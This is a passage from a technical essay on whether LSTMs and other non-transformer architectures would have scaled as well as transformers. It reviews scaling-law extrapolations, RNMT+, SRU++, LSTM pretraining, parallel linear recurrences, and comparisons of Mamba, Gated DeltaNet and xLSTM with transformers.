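To get the figure of 352, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the early transformer followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to allocate compute, which favored very large models trained on too little text. Researchers corrected the advice in 2022, and at this scale the correction reduces the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. A 2017-style transformer with a good balance of size and data would therefore have a gain of about 1,300 over the LSTM. Reading the gain directly off the fitted curves gives about 1,400.

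That number answers a particular question, namely how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The counterfactual holds compute equal, so it calls for the reverse calculation. An LSTM trained with $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP would match a 2017-style transformer trained with about 230 times less, or $6\times10^{19}$ FLOP. Both numbers come from the same pair of lines:

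$$230^{\,0.089/0.067}\approx 1{,}400$$

At equal compute, the LSTM's excess loss would be about 1.6 times the transformer's ($230^{0.089}$). The 2023 trend value is well below the compute used in the largest training runs. At the $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the factor of 230 becomes about 500.

In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found totals from 485 to 35,860 instead of 3,360. If the whole spread comes from the step from the LSTM to the early transformer, the gain from that step could be from about 50 to 3,800 instead of 352. Even a gain of 50 would be large, about five times the 9.6 that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models.

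### The reliability of the LSTM's curve

Gundlach and colleagues cite some outside support for the transformer's curve. A study by Porian and colleagues, which used the same tokenizer and similar data, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work to check the LSTM's exponent against, and the extrapolation depends heavily on that exponent.

The first version of the paper fits the curves only to results from $10^{16}$ FLOP upward. Anson Ho notes in the 2026 article for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP. If so, the LSTM slope was estimated from a roughly tenfold range of compute, over which the loss falls by less than 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues found that repeated runs of a 3-million-parameter model differed in loss by about 0.05. An error of that size at one end of the range would change the exponent by about 0.007, although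 fitting many points averages out some of the noise.

Even smaller errors in the exponents matter when the lines are extended. The experiments found a roughly sixfold gap between the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer at $10^{15}$ FLOP. If a sixfold gap is extended over seven orders of magnitude in the transformer's compute, it grows to about 1,200-fold with an LSTM exponent of 0.067, 270-fold with 0.072, and 6,700-fold with 0.062.

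Ho calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic and worries that the scale-dependence may itself depend on scale. The curves might bend toward each other at larger sizes, or the LSTM might level off, as it did on the later tokens in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. The factor of 230 requires extending the LSTM's line five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run that Ho describes, and the gain of 1,400 requires extending it eight, because an LSTM that matched the 2023 transformer would need about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Part of the gap at small scale may be extrapolated too. Ho places the 26-fold gain of the first version at $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP. If that is the transformer's compute, the matching LSTM would have needed nearly $10^{18}$, which is also more than the largest LSTM run used.

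The small LSTMs also have nearly all their parameters in the vocabulary table. The tokenizer has 50,257 entries, so at width 256 the table holds 12.9 million parameters. A single LSTM layer of that width has about half a million, or 4% of the total. In the transformer of the same width, more than half of the parameters lie outside the table. When Gundlach and colleagues enlarged the LSTM, most of the extra compute therefore went into scoring the vocabulary, and the recurrent part stayed tiny. Kaplan and colleagues left vocabulary tables out of their parameter counts because including them obscured the trend. These runs provide little evidence about how an LSTM scales once its recurrent layers use most of the compute.

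Gundlach and colleagues used one-layer LSTMs because one layer beat two at both ends of the range they tested. This agrees with Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs do best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. But by that rule, an LSTM 1,024 units wide should have four layers. Extending the one-layer curve to the compute of 2023 therefore estimates the performance of a network that nobody would have built.

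Two settings for sequence length bias the comparison in opposite directions. The transformer could learn from connections anywhere within its 128-token window. The LSTM carried its state through the same text, but training cut off the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, after 32 tokens. It could therefore never learn directly that a word was worth remembering for 50 tokens, which exaggerates the LSTM's weakness. But a 128-token window is short, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fell behind on later tokens, so a longer window would probably have increased the transformer's advantage. Small experiments can still be informative, since Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several essential scaling results with two-layer transformers and a context of 100 tokens. Those results were only about transformers, though, which unlike LSTMs have no state to carry across a long text.

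Gundlach and colleagues say that extensive tuning at every model size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that the field took many years to work out how to scale transformers. For example, the best-funded laboratories divided their compute badly between model size and training data for two years before the correction of 2022. In a world without transformers, the same work on scaling would have gone into LSTMs.

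There is some direct evidence that this effort would have helped. Hestness and colleagues found that their larger recurrent language models drifted above the power law when trained on more data. Retuning the batch size and learning rate usually removed most of the drift. Without this retuning, an experimenter would have measured a shallower slope than the networks could achieve. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the learning rate with size but used the same batch size throughout.

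Training methods also suit some designs better than others. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer one at a time and multiplied the gains, they got a factor of 21.7, but the whole switch gained only a factor of 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. An LSTM trained with methods developed for transformers could suffer a similar mismatch.

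The lack of attention in these LSTMs matters most for the counterfactual, because it puts them in version (a), the pessimistic case. The 77-fold gain at 2017 compute is similar to the 61-fold gain in translation over a 2014 recurrent system that also lacked attention. It is far above the 10- to 16-fold gain that the table by Vaswani and colleagues suggests over single recurrent and convolutional systems with attention. The comparison is loose because translation is a different task, but attention and careful engineering may account for much of the difference.

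Estimates are most reliable near the scale of the experiments. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), by the study's lead author, interpolates a 155-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023 for models trained with about $10^{18}$ FLOP. The experiments attribute a factor of 2.85 to the years from 2019 to 2023. That leaves a factor of about 54 for the earlier years, presumably mostly from the switch to transformers. The evidence reasonably suggests that a plain LSTM is at a disadvantage of a few tens at this scale. The claim that the disadvantage reaches the hundreds or thousands at larger scales depends on the slope.

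### One switch with growing returns

If the slopes do differ, part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms is a delayed effect of the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the transformer is $N$ times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times more efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody improves the algorithms in between. The method that Ho and colleagues used would still show a tenfold gain in efficiency over those seven years, because the original switch to the transformer helps more in larger training runs.

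Removing the transformer would take a factor of 9.6 out of the trend in the estimates from published results, but it would leave little of the trend in the account by Gundlach and colleagues. Of the total gain of 3,360 in their account, only a factor of 2.6 comes from improvements whose value does not depend on scale. Another factor of 3.7 comes from correcting how much data transformers receive. Researchers working on LSTMs would have found improvements of their own, but they could not have counted on a threefold gain every year.

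Byrnes accepts the paper's main conclusion but infers that some of its estimates must be inaccurate. The first version explained almost all of the progress that Ho and colleagues had measured, even though it omitted methods for handling long contexts, which should account for some of that progress. Ho is also cautious about relying on a single paper.

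## Recurrent and convolutional models with attention, 2014 to 2021

Several teams kept building recurrent and convolutional networks with attention after the transformer appeared, and their models are the closest real examples of version (b) of the counterfactual. At equal size, the best of them matched or beat the transformers of their day. However, the models were all small, and the teams borrowed a good deal from the transformer.

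### Giving the LSTM the transformer's training methods

The transformer paper changed several things at once. Besides self-attention, it used multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side; layer normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range; and label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the correct word. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google, 2018) applied these three methods to the company's 2016 LSTM translation system to see how much of the transformer's lead they explained.

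The result, RNMT+, has six LSTM layers that read the source sentence in both directions and eight that write the translation. The lowest of those eight attends to the encoded source through four heads, and the averaged vector goes to the other seven and to the output. The model has no self-attention. Chen and colleagues also made all processors update the weights together, whereas the 2016 system let them update at different times.

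| System | English–French score | English–German score | Billions of operations per example | Examples per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM, 2016 | 38.95 | 24.67 | – | – |
| Facebook convolutional | 39.49 | 25.01 | 15.7 | 80 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 | 6.2 | 160 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 31.2 | 50 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 28.1 | 30 |

RNMT+ scored slightly higher than the big transformer on both language pairs. It also needed 8% fewer training operations on French and 18% fewer on German (operations per example multiplied by passes over the data), so the transformer no longer had an advantage at equal training compute.

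The transformer still used less processor time. Both models took 120 hours to train on French, but RNMT+ ran on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16. On German, RNMT+ used 1.7 times as much processor time as the transformer. Idle hardware therefore probably explains part of the transformer's lead over Google's LSTM in the table by Vaswani and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues then removed the new methods from RNMT+ one at a time. On French, the model lost 0.67 points without label smoothing, 0.56 without multi-head attention and 1.32 without synchronized updates. Without layer normalization, training broke down. The three losses add up to more than the whole improvement over the 2016 system, so the methods' effects must overlap, but other changes can explain little of the improvement. The transformer depended on the same methods. It lost 0.9 points without multi-head attention, and its training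 became unstable without either layer normalization or synchronized updates.

Most of these methods were available before the transformer. Label smoothing dates from 2015, and both layer normalization and the synchronized training scheme date from 2016. Multi-head attention came with the transformer, but it works well as a link between two recurrent networks. Researchers without the transformer could therefore have built something close to RNMT+. They might have taken longer, because the 2017 paper gave Google's team a list of methods to try and a score to beat.

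Hybrids of the two designs did better on French when a transformer read the source and an LSTM wrote the translation (41.12) than when the roles were reversed (39.92). The half that writes the translation is more like a language model, because it predicts each word from the words before it. *How Much Attention Do You Need?* (Domhan, 2018) similarly found that a translation model performed well with no self-attention in that half. However, translating single sentences requires little memory, a limitation that also applied to the test of the hybrid by Bansal and colleagues.

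### Convolutions in place of self-attention

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, replaced only the transformer's self-attention. They kept the rest of its layout, including the normalization, the feed-forward layers and the residual connections that add each layer's input to its output.

An ordinary convolution of width 7 over vectors of 1,024 entries needs 7.3 million weights. The lightweight version needs 112, because it filters each entry of the vector separately and makes the entries share 16 sets of seven weights. A dynamic convolution computes new weights at every position from the current token's vector $x_i$. For one group of entries in a model that looks only backward, it comes to

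$$o_i=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{softmax}(W x_i)_j\;x_{i-j}$$

A dynamic convolution works much like attention, but its weights depend only on the current token. It can learn to look three words back after a certain kind of word, but it cannot search the earlier text for a matching word.

A translation model with dynamic convolutions, whose decoder still used attention over the source sentence, scored 29.7 on English to German, compared with 29.3 for the best published transformer. Both scored 43.2 on English to French. The German score was 4.5 points higher than that of Facebook's convolutional system, which was less than two years old.

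Wu, Fan and colleagues also measured how much self-attention itself contributed, using an earlier German test set. Their transformer scored 26.9. Replacing self-attention with ordinary convolutions of width 3, and adding one layer to keep the number of parameters similar, lowered the score to 25.9. Wider windows and the lightweight design raised it to 26.6, and dynamic weights raised it to 26.9, matching the transformer. In the table by Vaswani and colleagues, the big transformer had beaten Facebook's convolutional system by 3.2 points on German. Self-attention's advantage over ordinary convolutions was about one point, so perhaps two thirds of that lead came from the rest of the design and the training, although the test sets differ.

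The language model had no source sentence to attend to, so it used no attention at all. On the billion-word test that Jozefowicz and colleagues had used in 2016, it reached a perplexity of 26.67, compared with 26.73 for a transformer of similar size and 30.0 for the best single LSTM of 2016. The test suits convolutions because its sentences are shuffled, so earlier sentences don't help with prediction. Most of the model's windows were 63 tokens wide, enough to cover nearly any sentence.

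### Attention over an LSTM's own past

Language models had used attention of this kind before the transformer. *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues, February 2017) let an LSTM attend to its own recent outputs and use a weighted average of them to help predict the next word. Perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles fell from 85.2 to 82.0 with the same total number of parameters.

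"Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling" (2017) hypothesized that each output vector was used for too many purposes: predicting the next word, serving as the key that later positions match against, and supplying the content those positions retrieve. Splitting the vector into three parts, one for each purpose, lowered perplexity to 75.8. The transformer separates keys from values in much the same way.

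The gain had little to do with distant text. Perplexity was 76.1 when the model could attend to one previous position and 75.8 when it could attend to 15. A much simpler model, which joined parts of its last three outputs without attention, scored 75.9. The experiment could hardly have found a long-range benefit, since no window exceeded 15 words and training cut off the gradients after 20. The result is still a warning for version (b), because researchers could have the right mechanism and see so little benefit that they had no obvious reason to scale it up.

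Stephen Merity, who had led the work on LSTM training methods in 2017, returned to the idea with a much longer memory in *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019). Merity imagines a history in which the transformer's inventors never published, and presents a model that might have followed. The model, which he trained on one GPU at home, has four LSTM layers of 1,024 units, and one or more of them can attend to the previous 5,000 characters through a single head.

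Merity tested the model on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia file. Scores are in bits per character, the loss per character divided by $\ln 2$, and lower is better. With one attention head in the network, the model scored 1.076 after 12.5 hours of training. A head in every layer improved this only to 1.068 and more than doubled the training time. Transformer-XL, a 2019 transformer that carries memory from one stretch of text to the next, scored 1.06 with fewer parameters (41 million compared with 54 million). The best transformer in Merity's comparison, with 95 million parameters, scored 0.99.

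Without attention, the same network scored 1.330, but the gap exaggerates attention's contribution. Merity had not retuned the settings for that version, and other researchers' carefully tuned LSTMs without attention had reached 1.195 and 1.146. Attention probably improved the score by closer to 0.1 than 0.25.

### SRU++ and its savings

By 2021 a recurrent model with attention was ahead of comparable transformers on this test. Lei (2021), in *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence*, started from the SRU, one of the early recurrent networks that do most of their work in parallel. In an SRU, each entry of the memory depends on the previous value of that entry alone:

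$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+(1-f_t)\odot u_t$$

The new content $u_t$ comes from the current token through a matrix multiplication, which the hardware can carry out for all positions at once. Only the cheap entry-by-entry update has to run in order. SRU++ adds attention to the calculation of $u_t$. With the queries $Q$ and the attention output $A$ for the whole text, it computes

$$U=W\,(Q+\alpha A)$$

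and takes $u_t$ and the inputs to the gates from $U$. The learned number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the network begins as an ordinary recurrent model and brings in attention as training proceeds.

Lei compared models of similar size on enwik8. The recurrent models used mixed precision, which saves time by doing part of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per character | GPU-hours |
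|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 41 million | 1.06 | 356 |
| Merity's LSTM, attention in every layer | 54 million | 1.07 | 28 |
| SRU++, attention in all ten layers | 42 million | 1.022 | 37 |
| SRU++, attention in the last layer only | 42 million | 1.033 | 22 |
| SRU++, no attention | 42 million | 1.190 | 20 |

In SRU++, using attention in just one of the ten layers gave more than 90% of the benefit of using it in all ten. Placing that attention in the first layer worked much worse, probably because SRU++ has no position signal and relies on the recurrent layers below the attention to encode word order.

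Models of this size performed much worse without attention, but no worse with a recurrent backbone. The lack of attention may therefore explain much of the plain LSTM's disadvantage in the scaling experiments.

The savings in training cost need more care. Lei reports that SRU++ matched or beat leading transformers at a third to a tenth of their training cost. In the larger comparisons, scores are in bits per character for enwik8 and in perplexity for the other two datasets:

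| Dataset | Transformer: score, GPU-days | SRU++: score, GPU-days | Ratio of GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8, about 110 million parameters | 0.98, 64 | 0.97, 6 | 10.7 |
| Wikipedia articles, 247 and 148 million | 18.7, 22 | 18.3, 8 | 2.8 |
| Billion words, about 330 million | 25.2, 147 | 25.1, 36 | 4.1 |
| Billion words, 465 million | 23.9, 192 | 23.5, 63 | 3.0 |

The SRU++ in the last row has only two attention layers. The ratio of 10.7 comes from the only row where Lei marks SRU++, but not the transformer, as using mixed precision. Where both used it, the ratio was between about 3 and 4.

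These savings, too, are in time, whereas the counterfactual holds the amount of arithmetic equal. For the 465-million-parameter models, Lei reports batches of 98,000 tokens for 800,000 steps with SRU++, compared with 128,000 tokens for nearly a million steps with the transformer. The transformer therefore processed about 1.6 times as many tokens. The rest of SRU++'s threefold saving, a factor of nearly two, came mostly from faster execution.

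The same is true of the smaller models. With matched settings and no mixed precision, SRU++ reached Transformer-XL's score in a fifth of the GPU time, but its forward pass was also four to five times faster. Transformer-XL encoded position slowly, and Lei concedes that the public code for this may have been poorly optimized. The two models used roughly the same amount of arithmetic, and SRU++ scored 1.03 to Transformer-XL's 1.06. Transformer-XL needed 88 million parameters to reach 1.03, so SRU++'s real advantage was perhaps a factor of two.

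SRU++ relies partly on transformer research. It uses the transformer's scaled dot-product attention, and Lei could draw on four years of published work on training transformers. Merity's remark that there are usually far more efficient ways to achieve a result once people know it is possible applies to both models.

### Pretraining began with LSTMs

Much of the progress in language technology after 2017 came from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict ordinary text and then adapts to a particular task. Pretraining does not require a transformer. ELMo, introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), trains one two-layer LSTM to predict the next word and another to predict the previous one, then passes their internal vectors to a separate model for the task. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) reports that ELMo cut errors by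 6 to 20% relative to strong systems on a range of tasks.

ULMFiT adapted the language model itself. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) pretrained a three-layer LSTM, using a design that Merity and colleagues had published in 2017. They trained it further on text from the target task, and then trained it to classify. The same network beat specially engineered models on six classification tasks. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports that it misclassified 5.2% of the reviews in a standard film review dataset, or 4.6% when its predictions were averaged with those of a second model that read backward.

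Pretraining mattered more than the choice of architecture. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), Peters, Neumann and colleagues built three ELMo-style models, one each from LSTMs, convolutions and self-attention. The models differed in speed and accuracy, but all three beat the older method of one fixed vector per word on four difficult tasks.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2018 while developing the first GPT, a 12-layer transformer. The pretrained transformer averaged 74.7 over eight language tasks, a pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1, and the transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9. Removing pretraining thus lowered the average by about 15 points, while replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by fewer than 6. The LSTM had only one layer of 2,048 units and no attention. By a rough count, that layer had 23 to 34 million parameters, depending on the width of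 its input, compared with 85 million in the transformer's layers. A deeper LSTM with attention would probably have closed some of the gap.

The gap between the LSTM and the transformer varied widely by task. The LSTM was slightly better at recognizing paraphrases and only slightly worse at judging sentiment. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 73.7 to the transformer's 81.8. It fell furthest behind at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, scoring 30.3 to the transformer's 45.4, so its weakness extended beyond tasks that compare two sentences. The LSTM's results were also less stable when OpenAI tested the models without adapting them to the task.

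In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues ran a better-matched test, pretraining transformers and three kinds of convolutional network, all with about 230 million parameters, on the same web text. The best convolutional model beat the transformer on six of eight tasks, mostly by about a point or less. Comparing the best of three convolutional designs with a single transformer also favors the convolutions. On one set of tweets, the 1.2-point lead amounts to about four tweets out of 359.

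The convolutions did much worse than the transformer on tasks that require relating two pieces of text. They scored about 75% on MultiNLI, compared with 84% for the transformer, and about 70 on a reading-comprehension test where the transformer scored 90. When Tay and colleagues added one attention layer to the encoder, the MultiNLI score rose to 83%. As with SRU++, one attention layer nearly removed a serious weakness of a network without attention. The lack of attention may also have held back the LSTM in OpenAI's comparison.

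### The untested range

The largest SRU++ took about $2\times10^{20}$ FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Tay and colleagues observe that research on pretrained LSTMs declined as researchers came to prefer transformers.

A tie at one size is weak evidence of how quickly each model's loss falls as it grows. The billion-word results come closest to measuring this. Going from about 330 to 465 million parameters lowered the transformer's loss by 0.053 and that of SRU++ by 0.066. SRU++ did not fall behind, but the larger SRU++ also used a larger batch and fewer attention layers than the smaller one, and the sizes differ by a factor of only 1.4.

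The training conditions also differed from those of later models. Merity's network went through its training text 25 times, and the largest SRU++ went through the billion-word dataset about 100 times. With that much repetition, a model's score depends heavily on how well it avoids memorizing the text. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so resisting memorization better would help them much less.

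In 2020, a participant in an online forum predicted, with about 80% confidence, that within three years researchers would match the best language models of the time without transformers, for example with convolutions, LSTMs and better training methods. Another participant replied that people had tried this for years before the transformer and now had less incentive to continue.

Within about a year, SRU++ matched transformers on small benchmarks, though it still needed some attention. At larger scale, the prediction about LSTMs and convolutions failed. The recurrent models that reached billions of parameters around the end of the three years used newer parallel designs. The skeptic was right about incentives, so the failed prediction is weak evidence about the LSTM itself.

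## Modern recurrent models trained against transformers

SRU++ needed attention to match transformers, but newer recurrent models reach the same loss without it, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. They are the main evidence for version (c) of the counterfactual, in which researchers keep improving recurrence for years. Their loss falls with compute at nearly the same rate as a transformer's, so the delay would have stopped growing once researchers had such designs. It is much less certain how soon that would have happened, because the actual designers borrowed a good deal from transformer research.

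### Why a linear recurrence can train in parallel

The obstacle to training an LSTM in parallel is that its gates and new content depend on the previous output $h_{t-1}$. Combining several steps into one formula does not help, because the result is a nest of sigmoids and tanhs that does not simplify. The memory update itself is not an obstacle, since it is just a weighted sum of the old memory and the new content.

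A linear recurrence computes its gates from the layer's inputs alone. For one entry of the state, the update is

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t$$

where $a_t$ is the fraction of the old value that the network keeps and $b_t$ is what it adds. Neither depends on the state, so the network can compute every $a_t$ and $b_t$ in the text at once. Substituting one step into the next gives

$$h_t=a_t(a_{t-1}h_{t-2}+b_{t-1})+b_t=(a_ta_{t-1})\,h_{t-2}+(a_tb_{t-1}+b_t)$$

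Two steps have become one step of the same form, with multiplier $a_ta_{t-1}$ and addition $a_tb_{t-1}+b_t$. A processor can therefore merge steps 3 and 4 before anything has computed $h_2$. The parallel scan is an algorithm that merges steps in this way throughout the text. Take four tokens, with $h_0=0$:

| Token | $a_t$ | $b_t$ | $h_t$, computed in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
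| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.2 |

In the first round, one processor merges tokens 1 and 2. The multiplier is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and the addition is $0.5\times4+1=3$, so $h_2=3$. At the same time, another processor merges tokens 3 and 4 into a step with multiplier $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ and addition $0.5\times2+3=4$. In the second round, the processors compute both remaining values from $h_2$: $h_3=0.8\times3+2=4.4$ and $h_4=0.4\times3+4=5.2$. The scan takes two rounds instead of four steps. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a text of $L$ tokens takes $\log_2 L$ rounds, rounded up. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore takes 10 rounds.

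In exchange, the scan does more arithmetic than the ordinary loop, about three times as much according to Martin and Cundy (2017) in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*. That figure assumes that each entry of the state depends only on its own past. If a full matrix mixed the $n$ entries at every step, merging two steps would mean multiplying two matrices, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so Martin and Cundy kept the entries separate. The same algorithm handles the backward pass, which is also a linear recurrence but runs from the end of the text to the start.

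Making the recurrence linear limits what a layer can compute. Stacked layers with nonlinear functions between them can still depend on the past in complicated ways, but the number of nonlinear steps is fixed by the number of layers, whereas in an LSTM it grows with the length of the text.

### Matrix-shaped states

An LSTM layer with 1,024 units has a memory of 1,024 numbers, and doubling the memory quadruples the size of the layer's recurrent matrices. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that older recurrent networks model language poorly mainly because of this small memory, rather than because they are nonlinear.

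Newer designs get a much larger memory from few parameters by storing a matrix. Each token yields a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as in attention. The network multiplies every entry of the key by every entry of the value and adds the resulting table to its state $H$. To read the state, it multiplies by a query $q_t$:

$$H_t=H_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{T},\qquad y_t=H_t^{T}q_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i\cdot q_t)\,v_i$$

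With keys and values of 64 entries each, the state holds 4,096 numbers. The sum on the right is attention without the softmax, which is why this design is called linear attention. Unlike a transformer, the network keeps only the running total, not the separate keys and values, so its associations start to interfere with one another when there are too many.

The leading designs differ mainly in how they forget. Mamba-2 (2024) multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token. In the notation above, its update is

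$$H_t=\alpha_tH_{t-1}+\gamma_tk_tv_t^{T}$$

The xLSTM (2024) was developed by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM. Its main cell, the mLSTM, applies LSTM-style gates to a matrix state, but computes the gates without using the state. Gated DeltaNet also forgets gradually, and before it writes a new value, it partly erases what the state already holds under the same key. RWKV-7 (2025) uses a variant of that rule with a separate rate of forgetting for each channel. These updates are all linear in the previous state, so the models can train in parallel. The software often splits a text into chunks (64 tokens for the xLSTM), processes each chunk with large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs, and passes the state from one chunk to the next.

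These models took several years to develop. S4, introduced in 2021, came from control theory and used the same $a$ at every step, which turns the layer into one long convolution. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) brought the parallel scan to this family, and in 2023 Mamba let $a$ depend on the token. In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of linear model with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) describes these linear models as scaling in broadly the same way as transformers.

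### Comparisons at equal size

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes both designers of the original Mamba, compared transformers with recurrent models at four sizes, from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with a context of about 2,000 tokens. Mamba-3, which adds the previous token's input to each update and lets entries of the state rotate as well as fade, had lower perplexity than the transformer at every size. Its lead in loss hardly changed over an eightfold increase in size, going from 0.018 at the smallest to 0.015 at the largest. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet were also slightly ahead of the transformer at all four sizes.

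Mishra and colleagues included an older design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a 2014 simplified relative of the LSTM with a nonlinear update. They trained one set of models with 410 million parameters and another set of mixture-of-experts models with 7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1.1 billion. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Within each set, the models differed only in the layers that carry information between tokens and in the transformer's position signal.

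In *ParaRNN* (2025), Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple trained nonlinear recurrent networks of up to 7 billion parameters by making them parallel too. They used Newton's method, which starts with a guess at every state in the text and replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation near that guess. A parallel scan solves the resulting linear recurrence, and the solution becomes the next guess. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested. To reduce the computation in the scan, they simplified the LSTM and the GRU so that units no longer affect one another inside the recurrence. The parallel version ran up to 665 times faster than a simple loop.

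The perplexities from these experiments are comparable only within a row:

| Comparison | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahoti and colleagues, 180 million | 16.89 | 16.76 | 16.52 | – | – |
| Lahoti and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 10.51 | 10.47 | 10.45 | – | – |
| Mishra and colleagues, 410 million | 23.32 | 22.93 | 22.70 | 25.80 | – |
| Mishra and colleagues, 7 billion, mixture of experts | 14.94 | 13.73 | 13.89 | 14.80 | – |
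| Danieli and colleagues, 7 billion | 9.55 | 8.62 | – | 9.19 | 9.16 |

The transformer is last or nearly last in most rows, which is a reason to doubt the comparisons. Mamba-2's loss is lower than the transformer's by 0.004 in the 1.5-billion-parameter models of Lahoti and colleagues, 0.08 in the larger models of Mishra and colleagues, and 0.10 in the ParaRNN comparison. The test texts differ, and a real advantage could grow with size, but it seems more likely that some of the transformers had poorly chosen settings. For example, Mishra and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every design.

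The older cells stay close even under the generous assumption that a well-tuned transformer would have matched Mamba-2 in the ParaRNN comparison. The LSTM variant would then have been 0.06 behind in loss, which it could make up with about 1.7 times as much compute if loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$. The results on standard tests were mixed. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, the LSTM variant scored 62.5% and the transformer 63.0%, with Mamba-2 well ahead at 69.8%.

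This is hard to reconcile with the steep penalty that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small LSTMs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter models took roughly $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an LSTM trained with that much compute would only match a transformer trained with about 1/190 as much. The GRU results are also hard to reconcile with that penalty, because the GRU did not fall further behind Mamba-2 as compute grew. Its loss was 0.12 higher than Mamba-2's at the smaller size and 0.08 higher at the larger one.

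The networks differ in design as well as size. Gundlach and colleagues tested a single LSTM layer, whereas Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a 2024 transformer with their cells, and added a short convolution and a gated connection from Mamba. Mishra and colleagues object that such cells are much less expressive because their units can't interact. Danieli and colleagues reply that the feed-forward layers after each cell mix information across the units. Whoever is right, the penalty in the small experiments probably comes more from the shallow network around the LSTM than from gated recurrence itself.

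### Whether the exponents match

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a direct test of scaling. The team trained transformers and pure Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The data and training settings were the same for both. Gated DeltaNet had the lower loss at equal compute throughout this range. The fitted exponents were:

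| | Model size, $\alpha$ | Data, $\beta$ | Compute, $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The last column applies the formula for compute divided optimally between size and data. Taken at face value, its results would shift the comparison toward the transformer by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. But the team describes the exponents as statistically indistinguishable. Each fit has its own floor, and a slightly lower floor can make up for a lower exponent over the range of the data, so 35 measurements per design cannot separate the two.

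Another calculation from the same fits seems to favor Gated DeltaNet at large sizes. To reach a loss of 2.474, Gated DeltaNet needs about 1.2 times as many tokens as the transformer at 1 billion parameters, but at 70 billion the transformer needs 1.7 times as many as Gated DeltaNet. The small models had already reached that loss, so the 70-billion-parameter comparison describes very large models after a short training run. The team checked its forecasts against finished transformers of 7 and 32 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, but not against a large pure Gated DeltaNet.

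The xLSTM has the most extensive evidence of any pure recurrent model here. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Compute ranged from $2.8\times10^{18}$ to $8.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The xLSTM had lower loss at equal compute across nearly the whole range. They fitted a separate curve for each ratio of tokens to parameters:

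| Tokens per parameter | xLSTM exponent | Transformer exponent | xLSTM ÷ transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.94 |
| 44 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.96 |
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.98 |
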